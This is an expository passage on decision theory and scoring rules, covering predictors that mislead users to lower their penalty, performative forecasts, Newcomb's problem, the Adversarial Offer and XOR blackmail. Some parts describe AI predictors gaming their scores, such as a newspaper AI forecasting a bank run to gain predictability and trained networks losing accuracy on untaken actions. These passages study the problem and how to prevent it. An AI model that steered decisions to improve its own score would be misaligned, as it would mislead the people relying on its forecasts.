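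## Incentives: predictors who can gain by steering the decision

If a predictor cares about money or a score, the user can try to give it a reason to be honest. The contracts described earlier were meant to keep impostors away. This section covers well-informed predictors that may gain by misleading the user.

### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule rewards or penalises a predictor according to its forecast and what then happens. A common penalty is the forecast's squared error, or Brier score. If the predictor believes the chance is q and reports p, it expects a penalty of

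(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if the predictor reports what it believes. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report always gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report ever does as well. A flat fee is proper, but it gives the predictor no reason to be accurate, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*.

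The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for a near certainty. At the boatyard, the predictor can't change this term because forecasts don't affect the weather. But if a forecast affects the outcome, the predictor can reduce its penalty by making the outcome more predictable.

### Steering the user towards a predictable failure

Suppose a user must choose between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds 5% of the time. The user asks a predictor for a conditional forecast for each action, meaning the chance of success if the user takes it. The user then takes the action with the better forecast and penalises the predictor for that forecast's squared error. Nobody finds out how the other action would have gone.

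| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 5% | B | 5% | 0.0475 |

Understating A's chance of success cuts the predictor's penalty by about four-fifths. The user won't detect the lie from their record, because B does succeed 5% of the time and the user never tries A.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution for a user who always picks the action that looks best. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains that no symmetric scoring rule can ensure that a single predictor is honest with such a user. A symmetric rule ignores which outcome the user prefers, so it rewards a correct forecast of 5% as much as a correct forecast of 95%. If the rule is also strictly proper, it rewards both more than a correct forecast of 50%, so the predictor would rather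 the user pick an action that will almost certainly fail than one with an even chance of success.

The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each action, the user takes the action with the best forecast, and all bets on the other actions are void. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 67% for solar and 40% for wind, but the last trader knows that the chance for solar is 33%. If the trader corrects only that forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because bets on solar are void. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader profits from having corrected the solar forecast.

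*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honest forecasts, even about the action the user takes, if nothing is assumed about how the user chooses between actions. The proof relies on a user who picks the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are close to correct, so the predictor gains by getting them wrong.

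### Trying every action occasionally

A predictor can lie about an action without penalty if the user never takes it. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can reward honesty about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. The user can then divide each score by the probability of choosing that action, so that rarely chosen actions count for more when they are chosen.

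If the user takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, the predictor's expected penalty after this adjustment is the same as if the user always tried both. It is 0.2975 if the predictor is honest and 0.5279 if it gives A a 2% chance. Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry more weight, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

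With honest forecasts, this lowers the user's chance of success only from 50% to 49.55%. But the user would have to accept some chance of taking an action that might be disastrous, and Hudson notes that people often can't commit to this. The payments also become erratic. About once in 2,000 decisions, the user will try B and succeed, and an honest predictor will face a penalty of 90. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) applies random choice to markets in which traders buy and sell securities.

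### Giving the predictor a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a user who always follows the predictor's recommendation. They show that the user can get an honest recommendation by giving or selling shares in the project to the predictor.

Suppose each share pays 1 if the action succeeds, and the price of the next share equals the number already bought, so x shares cost x²/2. A predictor that recommends A buys half a share for 0.125 and expects to receive 0.25, a profit of 0.125. If it recommends B, it buys a twentieth of a share and expects a profit of 0.00125. The predictor therefore recommends A, and we can infer from the number of shares it buys how likely it thinks success is. This avoids the impossibility result because the rule isn't symmetric.

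The drawback is that the user must specify how much each outcome is worth and be able to measure it afterwards. The user also learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can't give the predictor a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended action's outcome except its expected utility. For example, a reward for forecasting the risk of a large loss would again favour actions whose results are easy to predict. If there are several experts, the user must also stop them from betting against the project, because an expert who did so could profit from giving bad advice.

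Boeken and colleagues show that the user can add a reward for accuracy without giving the predictor a reason to lie, if the reward is small enough. The user must know a minimum by which the expected utilities of any two actions differ, and keep the reward below it. In the example, the difference is 0.45. Suppose the predictor receives 1 for a success, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.4 × (1 − squared error). It expects 0.80 if it is honest and 0.43 if it steers the user to B. If the bonus is instead 3 × (1 − squared error), the predictor expects 2.75 if it is honest and 2.91 if it lies.

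They also suggest removing the reward for predictability directly. A user who can observe several outcomes of the same action can estimate how unpredictable it is and subtract that estimate from the penalty. A correct forecast for B is then worth no more than a correct forecast for A. This removes the incentive to lie, but it gives the predictor no reason to be honest about A, because a predictor that lies about A and tells the truth about B does no worse than an honest one.

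### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to score each predictor on how much more accurate it is than the others, and the scores add up to zero. For each action, the user considers only the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

Suppose Ana and Ben both know the true chances for A and B. If both say that A has a 2% chance, the user takes B and they each score zero. If Ben instead says 50%, the user takes A and Ben beats Ana by 0.23. If Ana instead exaggerates B's chance to 90%, the user takes B and Ana loses to Ben by 0.72. Neither can gain by steering the user towards a more predictable action, because that helps both equally.

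Hudson proves that with zero-sum scoring, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. No other symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. The user doesn't need to choose at random or put a value on each outcome.

The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities and cares only about its own score. If Ana and Ben both also profit from B outside the scoring, they can agree to make A look worse than it is without reducing their combined score, which is always zero. The predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take. The user could strengthen that incentive by always choosing an action on which the forecasts differ, but then even tiny errors in the forecasts would make the choice essentially random.

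Hudson tested the method on neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, training them so that they could learn from the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the forecasts became very accurate for the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions eventually fell sharply and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving, even when the competing forecasts differed slightly, which suggests that the method can work despite some disagreement.

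### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can affect the outcome even if the user never asks about particular actions. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

No forecast for these patients can be correct, because any forecast above 70% leads to extra care and a 20% risk of death, and any other forecast leads to a 90% risk. A predictor that minimises squared error will forecast exactly 70%, for an expected penalty of 0.13. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. A slightly higher forecast would save most of them but raise the expected penalty to about 0.41.

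Conditional forecasts solve part of the problem. The unit can ask for the risk with and without extra care, and the correct answers, 20% and 90%, don't depend on what the unit does with them. Boeken and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. But the predictor may still lie, because if it claims that the risk with extra care is above 90%, the unit withholds the care and the predictor's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 it would expect if it were honest.

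### When a correct public forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon showed that a public prediction can come true even though people react to it, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes Simon's argument using a graph.

Suppose a graph shows the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance of the event on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at the left edge, because no chance is below 0%, or above it at the right edge, because no chance exceeds 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, at what is called a fixed point. For forecasts with more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

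In the intensive care example, the curve jumps from 90% down to 20% without touching the diagonal. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the theorem rarely applies because continuity is unrealistic in social life.

There may also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast p to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

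p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published, so the newspaper can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although the bank's customers would much prefer 10%.

### Why a scored predictor may not report it

A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily lead the predictor to choose any of the correct forecasts. With squared error, the bank example works out as follows:

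| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The predictor does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run very likely. The forecast is wrong by 5.4 points, but the gain in predictability outweighs the error.

A predictor can gain by giving an incorrect forecast even if there is only one correct forecast, meaning one that matches the true chance it leads to. Suppose the correct forecast is 20%, and every 4-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by 1 point in the same direction. Under squared error, the predictor minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting 5%, which leads to a true chance of 16.25%. Its expected penalty is then 0.149, compared with 0.16 for the correct forecast.

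Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. They also prove an upper limit on the forecast's error. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the limit is the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the most the true chance can move per point of change in the forecast. In the last example, the limit is 45 × 0.25, or 11.25 points, which equals the predictor's error.

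For yes-or-no events, a user who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as they like by choosing a different scoring rule. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a model that also includes audits and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

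Another approach is to train the predictor to match the results of its last forecast, ignoring how the new forecast will change them. In the example with one correct forecast, if the predictor starts at 60%, the event happens 30% of the time. Its forecast then moves to 30%, 22.5% and 20.6%, and settles at 20%. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 50% ends up at 10%, but one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. Both final forecasts are correct, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the starting forecast.

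A correct forecast isn't always useful, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests and still have the highest possible expected loss. For example, if the chance of an event always becomes whatever the predictor says, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a higher expected squared error than any other forecast.

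### Predictors with a stake in the decision

A predictor may also want the user to make a particular decision, the same problem of differing goals that arises in delegation. Suppose the boatyard's forecaster sells boat covers and earns 5 whenever the owner protects the boats. On a day with a 19% chance of a storm, the forecaster can say 21% and make the sale. This raises the expected squared error by only 0.0004, so the owner would have to charge the forecaster more than 12,500 times the squared error to deter the lie.

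Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses this kind of conflict. Chen and colleagues explain that his compensation rules make up for what the expert loses when the user takes an action the expert likes less. Here, the owner would pay the forecaster 5 on every day without a sale. The forecaster would then have no stake in the decision, and even a small reward for accuracy would make an honest forecast the forecaster's best choice.

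The owner has to know the size of the forecaster's stake, and the compensation may cost more than the forecasts are worth. In the earlier example, where a fifth of days are unsettled, good forecasts reduce the owner's average cost from 10 a day to 6. Paying 5 on the other four-fifths of days would cost an average of 4 a day, which is the whole saving. If the forecaster agrees, the owner could avoid this by having the forecaster hand over the 5 from each sale instead.

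Often the user can neither pay the predictor nor check its predictions. Economists call communication under these conditions cheap talk, and the standard model is by Crawford and Sobel. Suppose a consultant knows the right budget for a project, while the client knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The client wants to spend exactly the right amount, but the consultant wants the client to spend 10 more, and the client knows about this bias. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they want spent.

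The client can't trust an exact figure, because the consultant would add 10 to it. But the consultant can credibly say whether the right budget is "low" or "high" if the dividing line is 30. The client then spends the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the right budget is exactly 30, the consultant wants the client to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The consultant therefore prefers 15 when the right budget is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so lying gains the consultant nothing. The client's typical error falls from about 29 to about 18.

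If the bias is b, as a fraction of the full range, the dividing line has to be at 1/2 − 2b. A larger bias lowers the line because the consultant is tempted to say "high" more often. When b reaches one quarter, the line reaches zero, so "low" no longer covers any cases and the consultant can't credibly tell the client anything. The client then spends 50 whatever the consultant says, even though both want to spend more on projects that need more.

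## Predictors of the decision-maker's own choice

Some predictors forecast what one person will choose and act on the forecast without revealing it. The boatyard's insurer, for example, grants a discount of 50 when it expects the owner to protect the boats. Decision theorists disagree about whether the insurer's skill at predicting gives the owner a reason to protect the boats.

### Newcomb's problem

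The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to the literature. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A participant can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that the participant will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

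Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and the participant's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the chance that the box is full is q, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000q on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever q is.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R about people who take one box, and also about people who take both. The average winnings are then

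one box: 1,000,000 × R

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − R)

If R is 99%, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The two sums are equal when R is 50.05%, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box whenever R is higher than that. In general, the threshold exceeds one half by the sure gain divided by twice the prize. At the boatyard, where storms come on one day in ten, leaving the boats out saves 10 a day on average and the discount is worth 50, so the threshold is 60%.

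In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) expresses evidential and causal decision theory as formulas. An evidential agent maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility in cases where the act is a. A causal agent maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a. Each agent calculates its average from its own model of the world, which may be wrong about the predictor.

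In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a third theory, which ranks the possible outputs of a person's decision procedure by what would follow from each. They compare the participant and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the participant's reasoning will likewise reach the same answer as the participant. A functional decision theorist therefore expects a full box if their reasoning leads them to take one box and an empty box if it leads them to take both, so they take one.

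The evidential and functional theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, a hidden lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional decision theorists do smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on what the person decides. They add that, before the predictor made its forecast, a causal decision theorist would make a binding promise to take one box, but would see no benefit in a promise not to smoke.

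In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with far more money than people who take both. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that people who take both boxes get the most they could from the boxes they were given. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision, unlike a problem that penalizes people for following a particular theory.

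### What "accurate" has to mean

High overall accuracy isn't enough to support the evidential argument. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that never fills the opaque box is right 99% of the time, but anyone who takes only that box gets nothing.

A predictor can even be right 90% of the time when it predicts one box, and 90% of the time when it predicts both, without giving anyone a reason to take one. Suppose it fills the opaque box for only 10 of 100,000 participants:

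| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 9 | 9,999 | $899 |
| Took both boxes | 1 | 89,991 | $1,011 |

The predictor expected ten people to take one box, and nine of them did, but it was wrong about 99.9% of the people who took one box. To compare the two choices, a participant needs the chance of a correct prediction given each choice, not the chance of each choice given the prediction.

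Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978) argued that the solution to Newcomb's problem is indeterminate because "highly accurate" might mean only that the predictor is usually right overall. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy for people who take one box and people who take both. Accuracy defined this way measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice.

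Even a predictor that meets this requirement may have an uninformative record. If it announced its past predictions to people who do whatever they are told, it would have been right every time, even if it had made each prediction by tossing a coin. If 90% of the people were obedient and the predictor tossed a coin for the rest, it would have been right about 95% of the time. Its accuracy for people who think for themselves would be only 50%, which is too low for an evidential decision theorist to take one box. Nozick's version partly guards against this, because the predictor has often been right about the participant's own past choices and about similar people facing the same boxes.

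### How the predictor makes its forecast

Neal adds the condition that nothing the participant knows should change their estimate of the predictor's accuracy. This excludes some predictors with good records. Suppose 80% of Scots take one box, 80% of English people take both, and the predictor uses only nationality. If there are equal numbers of Scots and English people, it is right about 80% of those who take one box and 80% of those who take both. But Scots who know their nationality can be sure that the opaque box is full. They should take both boxes under all three theories, and will get $1,001,000.

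The theories disagree if the predictor relies on a gene that participants can't observe. Evidential decision theorists take one box, because taking both would be evidence of the gene for taking both. Causal and functional decision theorists take both, because the gene doesn't depend on their decision. Some versions of evidential decision theory also recommend taking both, on the assumption that the gene works through inclinations people can notice in themselves, so the choice provides no further evidence.

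In a pragmatic version of functional decision theory, participants reason causally unless they can identify a process that matches their own decision-making and can gain from the match. A shrewd judge of character is a borderline case, because the judge may have a real sense of who will take one box but can't follow each person's reasoning in detail. Participants would like to convey that they will take one box only if the judge is perceptive enough to see that they will. People who know each other well might manage this, but most participants will take both boxes, and the judge will usually have predicted it.

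Neal also recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is realistic. He describes predictors that use only statistical patterns and existing technology but would be accurate enough for an evidential decision theorist to take one box. Their forecasts still don't depend causally on what the participant decides.

His answer changes for a nearly perfect predictor, which he argues would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it was a simulation. Participants therefore can't rule out that they are the simulation, in which case their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

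Suppose a participant thinks there is a 50% chance that they are the simulation, and wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. Taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000 if the choice is made in the simulation and costs them $1,000 if it is made in reality. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box, as they should whenever the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. Participants who can tell whether they are in the simulation can do even better by taking one box there and both boxes in reality.

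Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reaches almost the same threshold by considering whether the predictor might cheat. If there is at least a 0.1% chance that it can see the choice before finally filling the box, the participant should take one box. A causal decision theorist therefore has to be very confident that the contents are already fixed to justify taking both.

### The Adversarial Offer

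*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a trade in which causal decision theorists lose money, rather than just missing out on a prize as they may in Newcomb's problem.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 75%. The buyer has no way to randomise that the seller can't foresee.

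| Seller's prediction | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. At least one box is full whatever the seller predicted, so the two boxes' chances of being full add up to at least 100%. At least one box therefore has a 50% or greater chance of being full, which makes it worth at least $1.50. The buyer pays $1 for it and expects to gain at least $0.50.

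The seller expects to make money too. Whichever box the buyer takes, there is only a 25% chance that the seller failed to predict it and put $3 inside. She receives $1 and pays out $0.75 on average, for an expected profit of $0.25. After paying, the buyer agrees with her, because their choice is evidence that the box is empty.

Evidential and functional decision theorists take this into account before choosing, so they decline. The seller will probably have foreseen this and put $3 in both boxes. But if they changed their minds and bought one, she would probably have foreseen that too.

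### Why a slight edge is enough

A causal decision theorist will always buy one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random will be right half the time. Suppose she does better and is right with probability a, and she puts x dollars in each box she expects the buyer not to take. Two conditions must hold:

- The buyer is sure to buy if x/2 is more than $1, so x must be above 2.
- The seller makes a profit if (1 − a)x is less than $1, so x must be below 1/(1 − a).

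If a is above one half, 1/(1 − a) is above 2, so some amounts meet both conditions. With an accuracy of 51%, the limit is about $2.04. If the seller puts in $2.02, she expects to gain about $0.01 and the buyer expects to gain at least $0.01. With an accuracy of 60%, the limit is $2.50, so she would expect to lose money if she put in the original $3.

Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it had lost.

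### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The buyer's loss of $0.25 is only an average, and causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

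On Monday, a causal decision theorist treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. They expect to buy a box that has only a 25% chance of being full. They therefore expect to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, and they pay $0.20 to avoid it. If they had refused to buy anything on either day, they would have lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

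The problem comes from the choice the buyer expects to make on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist who somehow knew they would reason causally on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

### Can a causal decision theorist avoid the loss?

One defence of causal decision theory is that nobody can predict its followers well enough to exploit them. But the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, so the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable. A deterministic computer program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program cannot follow causal decision theory.

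Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. The buyer would then find $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. However, a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because one of the boxes always looks at least as good. The seller can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin, so that a buyer who chooses a box this way loses $1. The buyer will then choose a box directly, as before.

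In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Schwarz objects that this buyer relies on out-of-date probabilities. He thinks people should use their probabilities at the moment of choice, which take into account what they are inclined to do. A buyer about to take box 1 should think that box 2 is probably full, and a buyer about to decline should think that both boxes probably are. Since no choice is stable, the buyer should remain undecided.

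If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer expects to make a profit and has no reason to pay on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz thinks declining is intuitively better than buying, but he accepts that there may be no rational answer. His defence is therefore much stronger if the buyer is unpredictable.

Another reply is that the offer is too artificial to be a fair test of causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that it closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's advantages. They also want a theory that works for predictable agents, such as computer programs. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the seller has a financial reason to create the situation.

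Causal decision theorists can also argue that it is sometimes reasonable to want different things at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines them, they would pay to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would affect the prediction. After the examination, they can no longer affect it, so they take both. But the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer's influence over the boxes doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider the buyer's inconsistency much more serious.

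### Revising causal decision theory

One possible revision has buyers follow the plan they would have committed to earlier. On Monday, a plan to refuse both offers is certain to be $0.20 better than paying to cancel the sale, so the buyer doesn't pay and avoids the certain loss. But the seller has already made her prediction, so planning to buy a box looks even better. The buyer therefore takes a box and loses $0.25 on average.

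The revision can also make trivial decisions important. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines them on Friday, and they face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. They take one box on Saturday because they would have committed to doing so on Thursday. If the peppermint decision hadn't come up, they would have taken both.

Another revision allows for risk aversion. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) applies it to a similar problem, in which a person can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes containing $100 between them. The predictor puts all $100 in one box if it predicts that the person will take the other, and $50 in each if it predicts that they will take the envelope. An ordinary causal decision theorist always prefers one of the boxes to the envelope, although whichever box they take will probably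 be empty.

Solomon shows that a risk-averse causal decision theorist can choose the envelope. In his example, the theorist squares the probability of getting at least a given amount, which gives uncertain gains less weight. If they think there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected them to take the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box, they value each box at only $31.25.

The same approach gives some protection in the Adversarial Offer. A 50% chance of $3 would count as only $0.75, so the buyer would decline. But the seller could put in $5 instead, which would count as at least $1.25. She would still make a profit if her accuracy was above 80%. To be sure of a profitable sale to this buyer, she needs an accuracy just above 75%, rather than just above 50%. The buyer may also accept the original offer if they are confident that a particular box is full.

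Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more cautious revision that resembles the minimax rules for partly calibrated forecasts. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and another in which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set least favorable to it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so the buyer declines. In Newcomb's problem, the same person still takes both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one under every set.

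### What each theory must assume about the predictor

Causal decision theorists who don't revise their theory have to assume that nobody who profits from their mistakes can predict their choices better than chance. Weather forecasters don't threaten this assumption, because they predict the weather and not the user's decision. The assumption is much harder to justify when the decision-maker is a program whose code others can read.

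Evidential decision theorists can deal safely with a skilled predictor, but they need a good estimate of how accurate it is for people in their position, given each choice. Suppose the boatyard's insurer grants the discount every night, whatever it expects the owner to do. If the owner believes the discount depends on a forecast and always protects the boats, the insurer will seem right every day. The owner will pay an extra 10 a day on average and never discover that the discount would have come anyway. Different dangers arise when the predictor sends a message before the choice, as in XOR blackmail or, for functional decision theorists, Bomb.

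Functional decision theorists have to judge whether the prediction depends on their decision procedure or on a trait that merely accompanies it. Critics object that there may be no fact about whether two processes compute the same thing. For example, if two calculators display 4 and −4 for the same sum, whether they compute the same thing depends on what the minus sign means on the second.

The decision-maker doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose there is a chance s that the prediction always matches the decision, and otherwise the decision doesn't affect the prediction. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is better if s × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, so s only has to be above 0.1%. At the boatyard, s × 50 must be more than 10, so the owner should protect the boats for the sake of the discount only if s is above 20%.

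## When a predictor tells the decision-maker what it foresaw

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which keeps its forecast secret, some predictors send the decision-maker a message before the choice. They may decide whether to send it by predicting how the decision-maker will respond. The decision-maker then has to judge whether the predictor is honest and what to infer from having received the message.

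### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem called XOR blackmail, where "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor explains that it sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

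- The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter arrives, and she has to decide whether to pay. If the predictor never makes mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

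An evidential decision theorist considers only the two cases in which the letter arrives. Among people who get the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. She would much rather learn that she is one of those who pay, so she pays.

A causal decision theorist refuses because the house either has termites already or doesn't, and paying won't change that. A functional decision theorist also refuses, but by comparing the two rows of the table. Termites are equally likely in both, so being willing to pay only adds a $1,000 payment whenever the house is sound. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and people who would refuse lose $100,000.

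Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a competent predictor can reliably extract money from evidential decision theorists by sending them carefully constructed good news. The homeowner pays even if she knows her own inclinations perfectly, so assuming that people can notice their inclinations doesn't solve the problem.

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an unnamed correspondent agrees with Soares that never paying is the best plan beforehand, but suspects that paying is best once the letter has come, since anyone who pays must be in a house without termites. Soares replies that the homeowner's decision affects when letters arrive but not whether the house has termites, so anyone who pays is wasting $1,000.

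He adds that the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. 99% accuracy is enough, and even 51% can be if termites cost far more than the payment. Suppose the chance of termites is 50% before the letter arrives. With a predictor that is right 51% of the time, the chance of termites is 49% for someone who pays and 51% for someone who refuses. An evidential decision theorist values that difference at $20,000, so she still pays.

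### If the sender may be lying

So far, the sender has always followed the stated rule. Yudkowsky and Soares make this part of the problem and don't calculate what happens without it, but the arithmetic is short. Let h be the homeowner's probability that the sender follows the rule and predicts perfectly. Otherwise the letter has nothing to do with termites, and their probability is t whatever she does. If h is the same whether she pays or refuses, her expected losses are

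pay: 1,000 + (1 − h) × t × 1,000,000

refuse: h × 1,000,000 + (1 − h) × t × 1,000,000

The terms containing t cancel, so an evidential decision theorist pays whenever h is above 0.1%. A fraudster who can't predict anything and has never seen the houses could therefore send the same letter to every address, and any evidential decision theorist who saw even a 1-in-500 chance that it was genuine would pay.

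Keeping h fixed is a simplification, because the homeowner's response is also evidence about the sender. A fraudster writes to everyone, but a genuine predictor writes to payers only if their houses are sound and to refusers only if their houses have termites. If one house in ten has termites, payers are therefore nine times as likely as refusers to get a genuine letter. Taking this into account, the homeowner pays if, before the letter arrived, she would have put the chance that the sender was genuine above about 0.55%.

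The sender might instead follow the opposite rule, and write only to payers with termites and refusers without them. Paying would then be evidence of termites. If r is the probability that the sender follows this rule, and she again keeps her probabilities fixed, she pays only if h exceeds r by more than 0.1 percentage points. Few people could estimate either probability that precisely.

Causal and functional decision theorists don't need these estimates. They refuse to pay whether the sender is honest, fraudulent or reversed, as long as the sender can't put termites in the house or remove them.

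Some senders care more about what the recipient believes than about money. In *Bets and updating*, a stranger offers a bet on an election that the recipient considers a toss-up. The recipient wins $20 if the first candidate wins and loses $10 if the second does. The bet therefore looks worth $5, but a stranger who offers a bet may know something about the result.

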